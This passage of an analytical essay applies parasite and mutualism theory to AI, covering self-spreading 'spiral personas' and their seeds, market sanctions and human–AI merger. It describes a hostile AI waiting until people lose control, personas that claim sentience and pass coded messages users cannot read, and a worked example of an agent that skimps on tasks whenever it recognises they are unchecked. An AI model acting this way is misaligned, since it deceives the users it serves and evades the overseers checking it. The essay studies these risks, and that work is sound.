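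Frequent retirement could therefore discourage a hostile system from waiting a long time to act, but it also gives the system more reason to exploit people now. Early exploitation may be less dangerous than waiting, because people still control the system's power supply and chips and can learn from what it did. But retirement gives a system no such reason to hurry if it expects near-copies of itself to replace it.

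Good behaviour so far can't rule out this kind of waiting. Tests in which a system has reason to think it no longer needs people would be more informative, but a system that suspected a test could wait through that too.

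## AI personas that spread between users, read as parasites

In the spring of 2025, people began reporting online that ChatGPT had woken up. They said it had taken a name, talked about consciousness and spirals, and asked them to help more entities like it emerge. In *Persona Parasitology*, Douglas (2026) treated the episode as parasitism and used parasite theory to predict what would happen next. Douglas appears to be the only person to have made such predictions about AI systems in public use and set a date for checking one.

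### How the personas spread

*The Rise of Parasitic AI*, by the AI researcher Adele Lopez (2025), called these characters "spiral personas" and described their typical course. A persona emerged during long conversations with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's most used model. The user introduced it on Reddit, and the two often began a project together, such as a website, a manifesto or a campaign for AI rights. Many published "seeds", which are prompts meant to call up similar personas in other people's chats. Others saved "spores", which are files that let one persona resume on another model. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half worked.

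Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025 and a sudden rise at the start of April, just after OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 27 March. Other models could keep a persona going, but the vast majority of cases began with GPT-4o.

Lopez thinks most of the personas were parasitic, mainly because they reinforced their users' false beliefs, though psychosis was rare and many cases were benign. This is a looser sense of "parasitic" than the biological one, which concerns fitness. A commenter on Lopez's post objected that the users may have been sincere altruists who believed they were helping a sentient being. Lopez answered that a host's motives don't matter, which is true of parasites in general. But the commenter also pointed out that we can't predict which personas will spread without knowing why people choose to spread them, which parasitology doesn't explain.

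### What the sample can't show

Lopez searched by hand through hundreds or perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit. According to TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026), Lopez estimated about 10,000 cases at one point in 2025, across Reddit and four other platforms. Lopez put ChatGPT's daily users at about 190 million, which would mean about one case for every 19,000 daily users.

A search like this finds only people who post. Suppose 90,000 users kept their personas private and 5% of them were harmed, while 10,000 users posted about theirs and 60% of them were harmed. A researcher who read only the posts would find a harm rate of 60%, although the true rate across all 100,000 users was 10.5%. The sample also can't show how often personas lead people to post, since everyone in it posted.

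*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm, many of them from a support group. The chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages. The logs show what happened in the conversations, which Lopez could rarely see, but they don't include users who felt no harm.

### The text as the parasite

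Douglas argues that the replicator is the pattern of text that can pass between models and people, and that the persona is more like a symptom. So even a sincerely kind persona can belong to a harmful pattern. Suppose a persona wishes its user well and fears being forgotten. Its user feels sorry for it, spends every evening posting its seed, and stops seeing friends. The pattern spreads because the persona is sympathetic, without the persona deceiving anyone.

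Selection can shape these patterns only if their copies inherit differences. Douglas suggests comparing them to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold. A commenter on Lopez's post had made the same comparison and noted that a prion passes on very little information, because the other protein could already misfold. A seed might likewise only trigger behavior the model was already disposed to.

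There is fairly good evidence for such a disposition. TechRepublic reports that Lopez produced similar behaviour in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model whose training data ended in August 2024, before the personas became common. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that models can drift from their usual assistant persona. According to TechRepublic, emotional disclosures and philosophical questions about the model's identity caused much more drift than coding. Some of Lopez's users were also upset to find "their" insights in other people's posts, which suggests that the same ideas had arisen separately.

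*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly what the copies inherit. The experiment passed beliefs along chains of up to ten AI agents and wiped each agent's chat history between meetings. Some beliefs survived nearly intact. Others faded or became milder as each agent restated them, although agents kept passing them on just as often. For example, a call for AI rights became a vague promise to treat other minds as real. Most of the spreading messages also mentioned consciousness and resonance, whatever belief they carried. So these patterns can inherit content, but often unreliably, and much of their style comes from the models.

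### Four routes and the harm each should favour

In the trade-off model, a parasite gains from sparing its host only if it needs the host to keep spreading it. Douglas applies this to four ways a pattern can spread.

| Route | Biological counterpart | What the pattern needs from the user | Harm to users it should favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long private relationship | Close contact | To keep coming back | Low, perhaps even mutual benefit |
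| Posts that recruit other users | A carrier, such as a mosquito | To stay well enough to post | Higher |
| Text that developers later use for training | Spores left in the environment | To publish it once | Highest |
| Messages between AI systems | Close contact between AIs | Little or nothing | Unclear, with no selection for sparing people |

A persona on the private route never reaches anyone new, but it can still multiply if each conversation in which the pattern reappears counts as a copy. By that count, a user who returns every day for a year produces 365 copies, while a seed that 50 strangers each try twice produces 100. A persona that drove its user to a breakdown after a month would lose most of those 365 copies, so selection on this route could favour personas that do less harm to their users.

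Douglas acknowledges that posting is less clear, because a user's public breakdown might attract attention and help the pattern spread. Many of the posts may also have reached almost nobody. *A Religion With No Church* (Brinsa, 2026) repeats *The Verge*'s reporting that many accounts drew little or no engagement and that some users seemed to be writing for future training data.

Personas that spread through training should be able to do the most harm and still spread, but they also spread the slowest, because each generation requires a new model. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave a model a persona or belief and then trained a series of models, each on its predecessor's output. The tendency mostly didn't grow from one model to the next ("idempotent" means that repeating a step changes nothing further). This is evidence against a runaway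 process, though a pattern could still persist in training data without growing.

Douglas's claim about messages between AI systems seems too strong. Papadopoulos and colleagues also planted beliefs in teams of six coding agents. Harmless beliefs, such as a love of whales, generally spread more easily than harmful ones, and three of the six models tested did not adopt the belief that AI should dominate people. Developers had trained these models to reject such ideas, so there was selection against some harmful patterns even with no person involved. This selection was weaker in the other three models and might not work against less obviously harmful patterns.

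Agents outside the laboratory have also begun to exchange ideas of this kind. New Humanist's *Artificial intelligence agents seem to have created their own religion, Crustafarianism* describes Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, where an agent soon announced a new religion. But an agent's owner can tell it to found a religion, so the announcement alone is weak evidence that the idea arose or spread without human help.

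### The predictions

Douglas made four predictions in February 2026:

1. Distinct strains will appear, each suited to a particular route or audience. If the personas still look much alike in late 2026, that will be evidence against strong selection.
2. Features that help a pattern survive copying, such as a wish for continuity and the habit of spreading seeds, will become common to all strains. Decorative features, such as spirals and alchemical symbols, will be less stable.
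3. If developers or websites suppress the personas, variants that escape suppression will spread, perhaps within months.
4. Harm will split, with more very mild cases, continued severe ones, and fewer in between.

Douglas was least sure of the last prediction, and warned that distinct strains would take longer to appear if the phenomenon stayed small. If a generation takes about ten days, about 30 generations passed between February and December 2026. In that time, a strain with a 10% advantage per generation would grow from 1% of the population to only about 15%, while one with a 50% advantage would almost completely replace the others. So if the personas still look alike, strong selection is unlikely, though there could still be weak selection.

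### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI made the largest change to the personas' environment when it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025. Lopez saw the phenomenon decline noticeably that month. Users protested, and the company restored the model within days. OpenAI (2026) then announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. By then, only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day. If ChatGPT had 190 million daily users, that would be 190,000 people, or 19 times Lopez's estimate of the number of cases.

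After the withdrawal, developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, and according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers kept it in customised chatbots until 3 April. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were making their own replacements.

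TechRepublic, citing *The Verge*, reports that posts about the personas dropped sharply after February. A commenter on Douglas's essay notes that new cases stopped appearing at scale, and takes this as evidence that the behaviour came from GPT-4o's weights. On this view, OpenAI had trained the model to please people, some users very much liked mystical talk, and the seeds did little to cause the behaviour.

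This view is compatible with some copying. Suppose GPT-4o produced 1,000 new personas a month without any seed, and each persona led to 0.2 others on average. One month's 1,000 would lead to 200 more, then 40, then 8, for a total of about 1,250. Four in five personas would then have arisen without copying, and the copied ones would soon die out once the model was gone. Bird flu behaves similarly in people, who catch it from poultry but rarely pass it on.

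The drop also fits parasite theory, since a parasite that specialises in one host suffers when that host disappears. If so, the surviving patterns should be those that run best on other models, and their descendants should spread better there than the 2025 seeds did. Users had already moved personas to Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Claude, so such variants could have existed. But nobody seems to have compared old seeds with new ones, and TechRepublic's August report mentions no recovery in the number of posts. The drop is only one before-and-after comparison, and other things changed too, including the models that replaced GPT-4o.

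### What had appeared by late 2026

There is little evidence on distinct strains, because nobody appears to have published a systematic count. In August, TechRepublic still described a single phenomenon, with similar themes appearing across unrelated accounts and different companies' models. Lopez said that about half of the accounts in the original collection were still active and devoted to the topic. This suggests that some users stayed loyal, but it doesn't show that the pattern was reaching new ones.

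It also isn't evident that personas specialise in one route of spread. In Lopez's original cases, the same user often kept up a close relationship with a persona, posted its seeds and wrote manifestos for future training data. Douglas had said that such mixing would count against the usefulness of parasitology. The nonprofit CivAI found that about 30% of the personas it tracked went on to organise a project, such as a community, a manifesto or an effort to preserve and spread the persona. The other 70% might include a quieter strain, or their users might have lost interest.

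The best candidates for new strains are commercial products. Pollak's *Spiralware* surveys apps that offer spiritual guidance from named AI characters, aimed at followers of astrology, particular gurus or the idea of a "higher self". One character, the Architect, began in early 2025 as a free customised version of ChatGPT and is now a paid feature of a streaming service. Companies that depend on subscriptions have a reason to keep their users well enough to go on paying, as Douglas's theory would predict for long relationships. But people designed these products for chosen audiences, so their development is closer to breeding than to the spread of a wild parasite. There is also little evidence that they descend from the personas Lopez collected.

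Convergence is easier to find but harder to interpret. As Douglas predicted, the personas express a wish for continuity and tend to recruit, but they already did in 2025. Both selection and a common disposition in the models would produce these shared traits. The two explanations differ more over decorative features such as spirals, which should drift if only selection holds the pattern together. Spirals were still prominent in 2026, and the style in Papadopoulos and colleagues' experiment hardly depended on the belief being spread. Both findings favour a common disposition, although Douglas allowed that spirals might help the patterns spread.

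Lopez had already seen personas exchange coded messages that their users probably couldn't read, but there is no good evidence that such methods became more common because simpler ones failed. The clearest response to suppression came from users, who set up their own forums when moderators removed their posts. That takes planning but no selection among variants. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a brief warning in an agent's instructions made it almost immune to ideas that spread, but no one knows how long that protection would last against patterns that had adapted to it.

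Nobody can yet tell whether harm has split into mild and severe cases. Clinicians and journalists hear about the worst cases, while enthusiasts describe the ones they enjoy. Anyone who pooled these accounts would find two groups even if most cases lay in between. Testing the prediction would require following a random sample of users over time.

### Patterns that can be improved by reasoning

The main criticism of Douglas's approach is that these patterns can get better at spreading without selection, because an AI system can model its audience and rewrite a message to be more persuasive. Such directed variation could produce a more contagious seed in one step. Another commenter argues, much as Drexler does, that training rather than natural selection shapes AI systems. That objection applies to weights but not to seeds, which people and models constantly rewrite.

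Douglas replies that there is a middle ground, as in human culture, where people developed good ways of preparing food without knowing why they worked, because the methods that worked spread. Douglas tentatively expects any one AI's reasoning to cover only a small part of what many semi-random variations can explore. Selection also has an advantage when developers screen for bad intentions, because it can favour patterns whose personas mean well and happen to spread.

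Reasoning and selection probably both shaped the seeds. Lopez reports that users and personas deliberately designed seeds and tested them. Designing a seed is directed variation, and keeping the versions that work is selection, with the user and the persona as breeders. Working out how much each process contributed would require a record of the attempts. Many failed versions around each success would point to selection, while a seed that worked the first time, for reasons its maker had given in advance, would point to reasoning.

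Douglas lists four ways in which personas differ from parasites, and reasoning is one of them. Another is recombination. Anyone can paste half of one seed into another, so strains may not stay separate long enough to specialise, though Douglas suspects that a strong sense of identity makes personas harder to mix. The models that patterns run on also change within months, while many parasites have had the same host species for thousands of years. This turnover could favour patterns that work on any model, or drive most patterns extinct.

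The last difference from parasites is that people control the environment where the patterns spread. They can filter training data, limit what chatbots remember, or withdraw a model altogether. OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT because it had kept the weights private. If a similar pattern arose on an open model that thousands of people had downloaded, the model's developer could not take those copies back.

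## What keeps mutualists useful to each other, and whether AI markets supply it

Most people who pay for AI expect it to help them, so mutualists may be a closer comparison for many AI systems than parasites. But selection doesn't automatically keep a partner helpful. Soil bacteria called rhizobia live in lumps, or nodules, on the roots of soybeans and peas, where they turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them in return. Supplying nitrogen takes energy, and several strains often live on one plant, so a strain that supplied none could use that energy to multiply while the others kept the plant healthy. Biologists call such a strain a cheat, though the term doesn't imply intent.

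Biologists have two main explanations for why cheats don't always win. Sometimes one partner can leave descendants only if the other does. In other cases, a host chooses its partners or imposes sanctions by withdrawing benefits from a partner that doesn't deliver. Findings about mutualists apply to AI only if AI markets supply something similar.

### Partners that reproduce together

Suppose an insect has ten offspring, and all of them inherit a microbe that lives inside it. A harmful strain of the microbe takes so much food that the insect has only eight offspring, but it also infects five unrelated insects. The harmful strain leaves 13 copies and the original leaves 10, so the harmful strain spreads. If the microbe can't infect unrelated insects, the harmful strain leaves only eight copies and dies out, and a strain that helped its host have eleven offspring would do best. Vertical transmission,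 from a host to its own offspring, should therefore favour helpful microbes, while horizontal transmission, between unrelated hosts, can favour harmful ones.

In 1991, James Bull, Ian Molineux and William Rice reported an experiment on this using viruses that infect bacteria. When Bull's team created conditions that favoured vertical transmission, the viruses became much milder within a few dozen generations, according to the science writer Carl Zimmer (2005).

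Sachs and Wilcox (2005), in *A shift to parasitism in the jellyfish symbiont Symbiodinium microadriaticum*, compared two kinds of transmission in algae that live inside jellyfish. In one treatment, the algae passed only from parent jellyfish to offspring, and in the other they had to infect unrelated jellyfish. The infectious algae came to multiply faster inside their hosts and leave them at a higher rate, and their hosts grew and reproduced less.

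In the sea, however, such algae mostly reach their hosts through the water and are still mutualists, which vertical transmission can't explain. Sachs and Wilcox also found a trade-off between the harm algae did and their own fitness, which may limit how far infectious partners turn into parasites.

The best evidence from nature concerns *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that lives in insects' cells and passes from mothers to their young. When an infected male mates with an uninfected female, many of the eggs die. Infected females don't lose eggs this way, so the infection can spread even if it makes them less fertile. One strain spread more than 700 km through Californian fruit flies within a decade.

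Weeks, Turelli and colleagues (2007), in *From Parasite to Mutualist*, tested the flies again less than 20 years later. In early laboratory tests, infected females had laid about 19% fewer eggs than uninfected ones, but infected females from flies collected in 2004 laid about 10% more. To find out whether the bacterium or the fly had changed, the researchers bred the 1988 bacteria into the newer flies and the newer bacteria into the 1988 flies. Egg numbers depended on the bacteria, not the flies' own genes. These flies have 10 to 15 generations a year, so the change took at most about 300 generations.

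The change was smaller among wild-caught flies. Infected females laid about 8% fewer eggs than uninfected ones in 1988–89 and about 3% more in 1992–93, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.06).

The bacteria did not become less harmful to uninfected females, though. When these females mated with young infected males, about 92% of their eggs still died. Models had predicted that selection on the bacteria would not directly change this harm, since males don't pass the bacteria on. A partner that benefits when its host does can therefore still harm others.

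Vertical transmission also does not stop harmful variants from arising. Another *Wolbachia* variant passes from mother to young, yet it multiplies massively in a related fly and shortens the fly's life. Chrostek and Teixeira (2015), in *Mutualism Breakdown by Amplification of Wolbachia Genes*, traced the harm to extra copies of a stretch of just eight genes.

Horizontal transmission doesn't always end a mutualism. Shapiro, Williams and Turner (2016), in *Evolution of parasitism and mutualism between filamentous phage M13 and Escherichia coli*, used a virus that made bacteria grow faster in their lab set-up. They moved the populations to fresh food 20 times, and in some treatments they added uninfected bacteria each time. Infected bacteria ended up growing fastest where the virus could spread both from parent to offspring and between unrelated bacteria. But the same viruses no longer helped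 bacteria of the original strain, which had not evolved alongside them. An AI product could remain useful to people who have adapted to it while becoming worse for new users.

### Agents with a single owner

An AI agent shares its owner's fate if it can multiply only when the owner prospers. Suppose a haulage firm builds an agent that nobody else can use. The firm runs more copies as it grows, but all of them disappear if the agent ruins the firm. Suppose instead that a vendor sells an agent to 10,000 such firms. If the agent ruins one of them, it loses only 0.01% of its copies. If the money it extracts from that firm pays for advertising that wins two new customers, the agent ends up with more copies than before, much as the greedy microbe does.

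Most commercial AI spreads in the second way, because developers make money by selling the same model to many customers. Even an agent that serves only one firm usually runs on a base model that thousands of other firms also use. If that firm fails, the agent's instructions go out of use, but the other firms keep using the model's weights.

Exclusive ownership also ties an agent's success to its owner's, and the owner may not be the person the agent deals with. A bank's lending agent would be copied more if it made the bank grow, even if the growth came from loans that borrowers couldn't repay, which would put those borrowers in the position of the uninfected flies.

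### Plants that punish poor suppliers

Soybeans get their rhizobia from the soil, so they can't rely on vertical transmission to keep the bacteria helpful. *Host sanctions and the legume–rhizobium mutualism* (Kiers, Rousseau and colleagues, 2003) tested whether the plants punish bacteria that supply no nitrogen. Kiers's team replaced the air around a normally helpful strain with argon and oxygen, which left it almost no nitrogen to convert. UC Davis' *Cooperation is a No-brainer for Symbiotic Bacteria* reports that this cut the supply to 1% of normal. The researchers did this to whole plants, to half of a root system and to single nodules. The deprived bacteria's reproductive success fell by about half, apparently because the plants gave them less oxygen.

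A cheat that loses half its offspring this way must produce twice as many to make up the loss. The plants also punished bacteria that couldn't supply nitrogen, so the sanction seems to depend only on how much nitrogen arrives. A plant doesn't have to distinguish cheats from bacteria that are unable to help.

In a later experiment, Kiers (2006) set the bacteria's nitrogen supply at about 1%, 17%, 33%, 50% and 100% of its potential. The bacteria's fitness rose with the amount they supplied, which suggests that plants punish in proportion to the shortfall. Sanctions also became more severe when the plants received nitrate, a source of nitrogen that doesn't depend on the bacteria.

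Whether pea plants sanction a strain of rhizobia depends on which other strains are available. Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues (2026), in *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia*, used a strain that supplies about 30% as much nitrogen as the best one. The plants sanctioned it when the best strain was also present, but not when the only alternative supplied no nitrogen.

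These sanctions are slow and not very precise. After four weeks, the bacteria that could still reproduce were smaller but no fewer, though in earlier work with the same strains, their numbers had collapsed by eight weeks. Different strains can also share a nodule, and Underwood and colleagues found that peas treat them alike. The plants punished mixed nodules as a whole, so a cheat doesn't gain much by sharing one, but the good strain suffers too.

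Plants also impose sanctions only after the bacteria have entered the root. According to *Competition, Nodule Occupancy, and Persistence of Inoculant Strains*, plants don't seem to select strains at entry by how much nitrogen they supply, and strains that are good at entering roots often outcompete strains that supply more nitrogen.

### Sanctions in AI markets

| What people do | Nearest biological counterpart | What it requires |
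|---|---|---|
| A user cancels a subscription | A plant cuts a nodule's oxygen | The user notices poor service and has something better to turn to |
| A developer retrains a model | None, since a plant can't rewrite its bacteria's genes | The developer can measure the fault it wants to remove |
| A developer withdraws a model | A whole nodule breaks down early | The developer controls all the copies and has reason to give up the income |
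| A firm keeps an agent to itself | A host passes its microbes only to its offspring | The agent can't gain by reaching other firms |

Cancelling a service is the closest match to what soybeans do, and it works well when customers can judge the service. If a translation agent produces nonsense, its customers can leave within a day, much faster than a pea plant can starve a nodule. Buyers can also read reviews and run trials before they sign up, which plants can't do with bacteria. But the agent with the best advertising may win customers from a better one, just as some bacteria that supply little nitrogen win places on roots.

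Poor service is harder for AI users to detect than for soybeans. The plant uses up the nitrogen it receives, so a shortage affects it directly. A person who asks an AI for legal advice may not learn for years whether the advice was any good. *Explaining the persistence of less-mutualistic rhizobia despite legume host sanctions* suggests that bacteria may sometimes use chemicals to manipulate the plant's metabolism, so that their own success no longer depends on the benefit they provide. An agreeable assistant that endorses its users' mistakes also gets rewarded without helping them.

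Having an alternative matters as much as detecting poor performance. Customers have little reason to leave a tax assistant that answers only 30% of difficult questions correctly if every other assistant on the market does the same, but they have a reason to cancel if a rival answers 90% correctly. In the soybean experiment, the added nitrate was a different kind of alternative because it let the plant do without its partner. Similarly, a firm that still employs accountants can drop a poor accounting agent immediately, but one that dismissed them three years ago may have to keep it. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology notes that, as people rely on AI for memory, decisions and coordination, they may find it increasingly difficult to function without it. That dependence would weaken sanctions at a time when they were becoming more important.

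Companies often sell AI in bundles, which resemble mixed nodules. Suppose a customer pays for a team of five agents and cancels if the team's output falls by more than 30%. One idle agent reduces output by 20%, so the customer keeps the team, including that agent. With two idle agents, the customer would cancel. Unlike a helpful bacterium, though, the vendor can inspect the team and remove idle agents before the customer leaves.

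Retraining could be more powerful than anything a plant can do, because it changes the partner instead of starving it. It can remove a fault from every copy without one variant outcompeting another. In the Price equation, this counts as change during copying rather than selection. But developers can train only against faults they can detect, and a model may learn to hide a fault instead of losing it.

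A soybean that gets too little nitrogen from its root bacteria can cut their oxygen supply itself. When an AI model serves a user poorly, only the developer can retrain or withdraw it, and the developer may have no reason to while the user keeps paying. People who aren't customers have even less power. If an employer's screening agent wrongly rejects job applicants, the applicants can't cancel it, and the employer may never learn of the mistake. The market gives applicants no sanction, so legislators would have to create one, such as a right to sue.

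### Partners that know when someone is watching

Rhizobia can't foresee a sanction, so selection has to reduce the number of cheats over generations. A planning agent might behave well from the start because it predicts the sanction. Suppose an agent gains 1 unit by skimping on a task, but loses a customer worth 50 units if the customer finds out. The customer checks 5% of tasks at random. If the agent can't tell which ones, it loses 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 units on average each time it skimps, so it does better by working properly every time, and the customer might never have to cancel.

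The result changes if the agent can often recognise a check. Suppose it recognises nine checks in ten and never mistakes an ordinary task for a check. It works properly on the checks it recognises. The remaining tasks are 95.5% of the total, and the customer checks only about one in 190 of them. By skimping on one of these tasks, the agent gains 1 unit and loses about 0.26 units on average. It therefore skimps on all of them, while the customer finds that 90% of the checked tasks are fine.

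Checking more often would help only if the agent couldn't recognise the extra checks. Choosing which tasks to check after the agent has finished them works better, because the agent can't tell in advance which ones will be checked. Measuring the results of every task, as the soybean in effect does with nitrogen, is better still. Both methods depend on records that the agent can't alter, and neither helps much when even an expert can't judge the work.

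A planner can also weaken sanctions directly. It might store a firm's records in a form that no rival can read, or encourage the firm to close the department that used to do the planner's work. Bacteria could evolve something similar, but only if the right mutations arose. Sanctions also don't give customers a way to detect a planner that serves people well only until it no longer needs them.

### How often mutualisms break down

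Biologists long regarded cheating as a constant threat to mutualism. *Carbon allocation and competition maintain variation in plant root mutualisms* sets out the usual argument that selection favours partners that take the full benefit and give less in return, so mutualisms should collapse unless something stabilises them. *Mutualisms in a changing world* (2010) distinguishes three ways a mutualism can break down. A partner can become harmful, the partners can switch to new partners, or they can abandon the relationship.

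In 2006, Joel Sachs and Ellen Simms examined how mutualisms break down, and in 2017 Megan Frederickson concluded that such breakdowns are rare. The two positions are compatible, because breakdowns can happen in several ways and still be rare. Cheats also needn't destroy a mutualism. *Carbon allocation and competition maintain variation in plant root mutualisms* cites Sachs and Simms to support the claim that helpful partners and cheats can coexist over long evolutionary periods.

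Cheats may also be less common than they seem. *Cheaters must prosper* (2015) counts a poor partner as a cheat only if providing less benefit increases its own fitness. Its survey found many reports of low-quality partners but very little fitness data showing that any of them met this standard. A bacterium that supplies little nitrogen and also multiplies slowly is not a cheat by this definition, and selection will tend to remove it without any sanctions.

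Many models of mutualism assume that giving something to a partner always leaves the giver worse off, which guarantees that cheating benefits the cheater. *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability* drops that assumption. In its simulations, there were many situations in which neither the plant nor the fungus could gain at the other's expense. For instance, a plant that makes more sugar than it can use may lose nothing by giving some away.

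To show that selection favours cheating among AI agents, one would therefore need evidence that an agent spreads faster because its service is poor, not just that its service is poor. Poor service could plausibly help an agent spread where good work costs more, as in the market for arithmetic, where agents that wrote less made more money and more mistakes. This is less plausible where a careful answer costs no more to produce than a careless one.

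Mutualisms rarely break down in nature, but this is only modestly reassuring, because those that collapsed early are mostly missing from the record, as are parasites that destroyed their hosts. AI products are only a few years old, so it is too early to know which will stay useful.

### Who gets the larger share

A stable mutualism can still be unequal. In 2003, Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann showed that when two mutualists evolve at different speeds, the slower one can end up with the larger share of the benefits. Biologists call this the Red King effect, the opposite of the Red Queen effect, in which the faster species gains more.

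This can happen in a simple game where AI agents and their users repeatedly divide the gains from working together, and each side can yield or hold out.

| | Users yield | Users hold out |
|---|---|---|
| **Agents yield** | 3 each | Agents 2, users 4 |
| **Agents hold out** | Agents 4, users 2 | 0 each |

If a fraction *y* of the other side yields, yielding earns 3*y* + 2(1 − *y*) = 2 + *y* on average, and holding out earns 4*y*. Yielding is better when *y* is below two thirds. Suppose half of each side yields at first, so yielding earns 2.5 and holding out earns 2. Both sides start to yield more, but the agents change faster and pass two thirds first. Users then do better by holding out, so they start to yield less, which gives the agents even more reason to yield. In the end the agents always yield and the users never do, so the users get 4 and the agents get 2.

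The advantage reverses if 80% of each side yields at first. Holding out then earns 3.2 and yielding earns 2.8. The agents again change first, but this time they end up holding out and the users end up yielding. *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects* (Gao, Li and Wang, 2015) shows that the advantage can also switch sides when a model includes rewards, unequal payoffs or unequal numbers of partners. So we can't tell who will gain more just from knowing that AI changes faster than people.

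The model may still be useful for thinking about commitment. *The extended phenotypes of marine symbioses* describes the Red King idea as a slower host repeatedly "demanding" that its faster-evolving partner become generous again. Laws can have a similar effect because they are slow to change. If a law entitles every customer to a refund for harmful advice, AI companies have to adapt to it because they can't weaken it one sale at a time. Similarly, an AI system that a hospital can't replace for ten years becomes the slow partner, and the hospital has to adapt to it.

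Planning weakens the argument further. The fast side loses in this game because it does whatever benefits it at the moment, and so yields too early. An agent that foresaw this could hold out until the users gave in, and so gain the slow side's advantage while still adapting quickly.

### Humans and AI as one unit of selection

Shared fate is strongest when two partners become one organism. Sachs and Bull showed how quickly this can begin. According to Zimmer, they gave each of two competing viruses a gene that protects bacteria from a different antibiotic, then added both antibiotics, so that only bacteria carrying both viruses survived. After 50 rounds, one virus was making 50 times as many copies as at the start, and the other 1,000 times as many. The two viruses' genomes often travelled in a single coat, and by about round 20 one virus had lost the ability to make its own.

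Rainey and Hochberg's suggestion that humans and AI could merge in this way doesn't require AI to copy itself. Their opening, reproduced in Bownds's *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), imagines a worldwide system that doesn't replicate but advises people, mediates between them and learns from them. The system might emerge partly through competitive and economic pressures. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025), Rainey and Hochberg think it is hard to predict whether such a transition would be adaptive.

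Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, sets a stricter test, under which combinations of humans and AI would have to vary, reproduce as combinations and pass on their traits. The clearest candidate is AI that children inherit from their parents. A single worldwide system fails because it has no offspring, though it could change which people and groups do well. If AI formed its own evolving lineages, they could become partners of humans, but Rainey expects conflicts of interest that would have to be contained by policing, sanctions or partner choice.

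*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) had already described how that could work. A law would require everyone to have an AI device and to copy its contents to a device for each child. Families whose devices helped them raise more children would leave more copies of both their genes and their AI.

Rainey supports the idea with an experiment on mixtures of red and green bacteria. Every 48 hours, researchers kept the 30 of 60 mixtures that were closest to an even balance and used each to start two new ones. The green bacteria grow faster, and they took over completely in a comparison group where the researchers chose mixtures at random. But selection on whole mixtures preserved the balance for 35 rounds. Such selection can therefore outweigh competition within a mixture, at least while someone keeps choosing the balanced ones.

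The timescale is a serious problem for applying this to people. With human generations of about 25 years, 35 rounds would take 875 years. If developers updated the AI every month, it would change 300 times in one generation, so what a child inherited might have little to do with what had helped the parents. Rainey argues that AI could create dependence quickly because it learns from its users and responds to them in real time. That is plausible, but such learning isn't selection on families, and it could make people dependent on an AI system whether or not the system was good for them.

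Firms could reproduce much faster than families. Rainey points out that businesses vary and compete but don't usually have offspring. If an AI system held a firm's routines, training methods and ways of making decisions, someone could copy it to a new place, recruit staff and have a similar firm running within weeks. Markets could then select among combinations of firm and AI. The AI would share the firm's fate, but the staff would not, since the new firm could hire anyone. Rainey expects such firms to choose and keep staff by how well they follow the AI's routines.

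Even a true merger would guarantee only that the partners needed each other. When two microbes formed the ancestor of plant and animal cells, one gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, while the other became the mitochondria and lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that humans could end up in the position of the mitochondria, and that having created AI would not protect them. Hochberg is less worried. He told the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology that many past transitions involved a loss of autonomy but led to more complex and stable forms of organisation, though that may not reassure people who value their autonomy.

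Neither author claims a merger is certain. *When does a tool become part of an individual?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, says the 2026 paper clarifies how one could recognise such a transition. The inheritance law would also need a government to enforce it, and Rainey fears that states or political and religious groups would interfere with what the devices pass on. If a government decided which algorithms children received, it would be selectively breeding AI and perhaps people.
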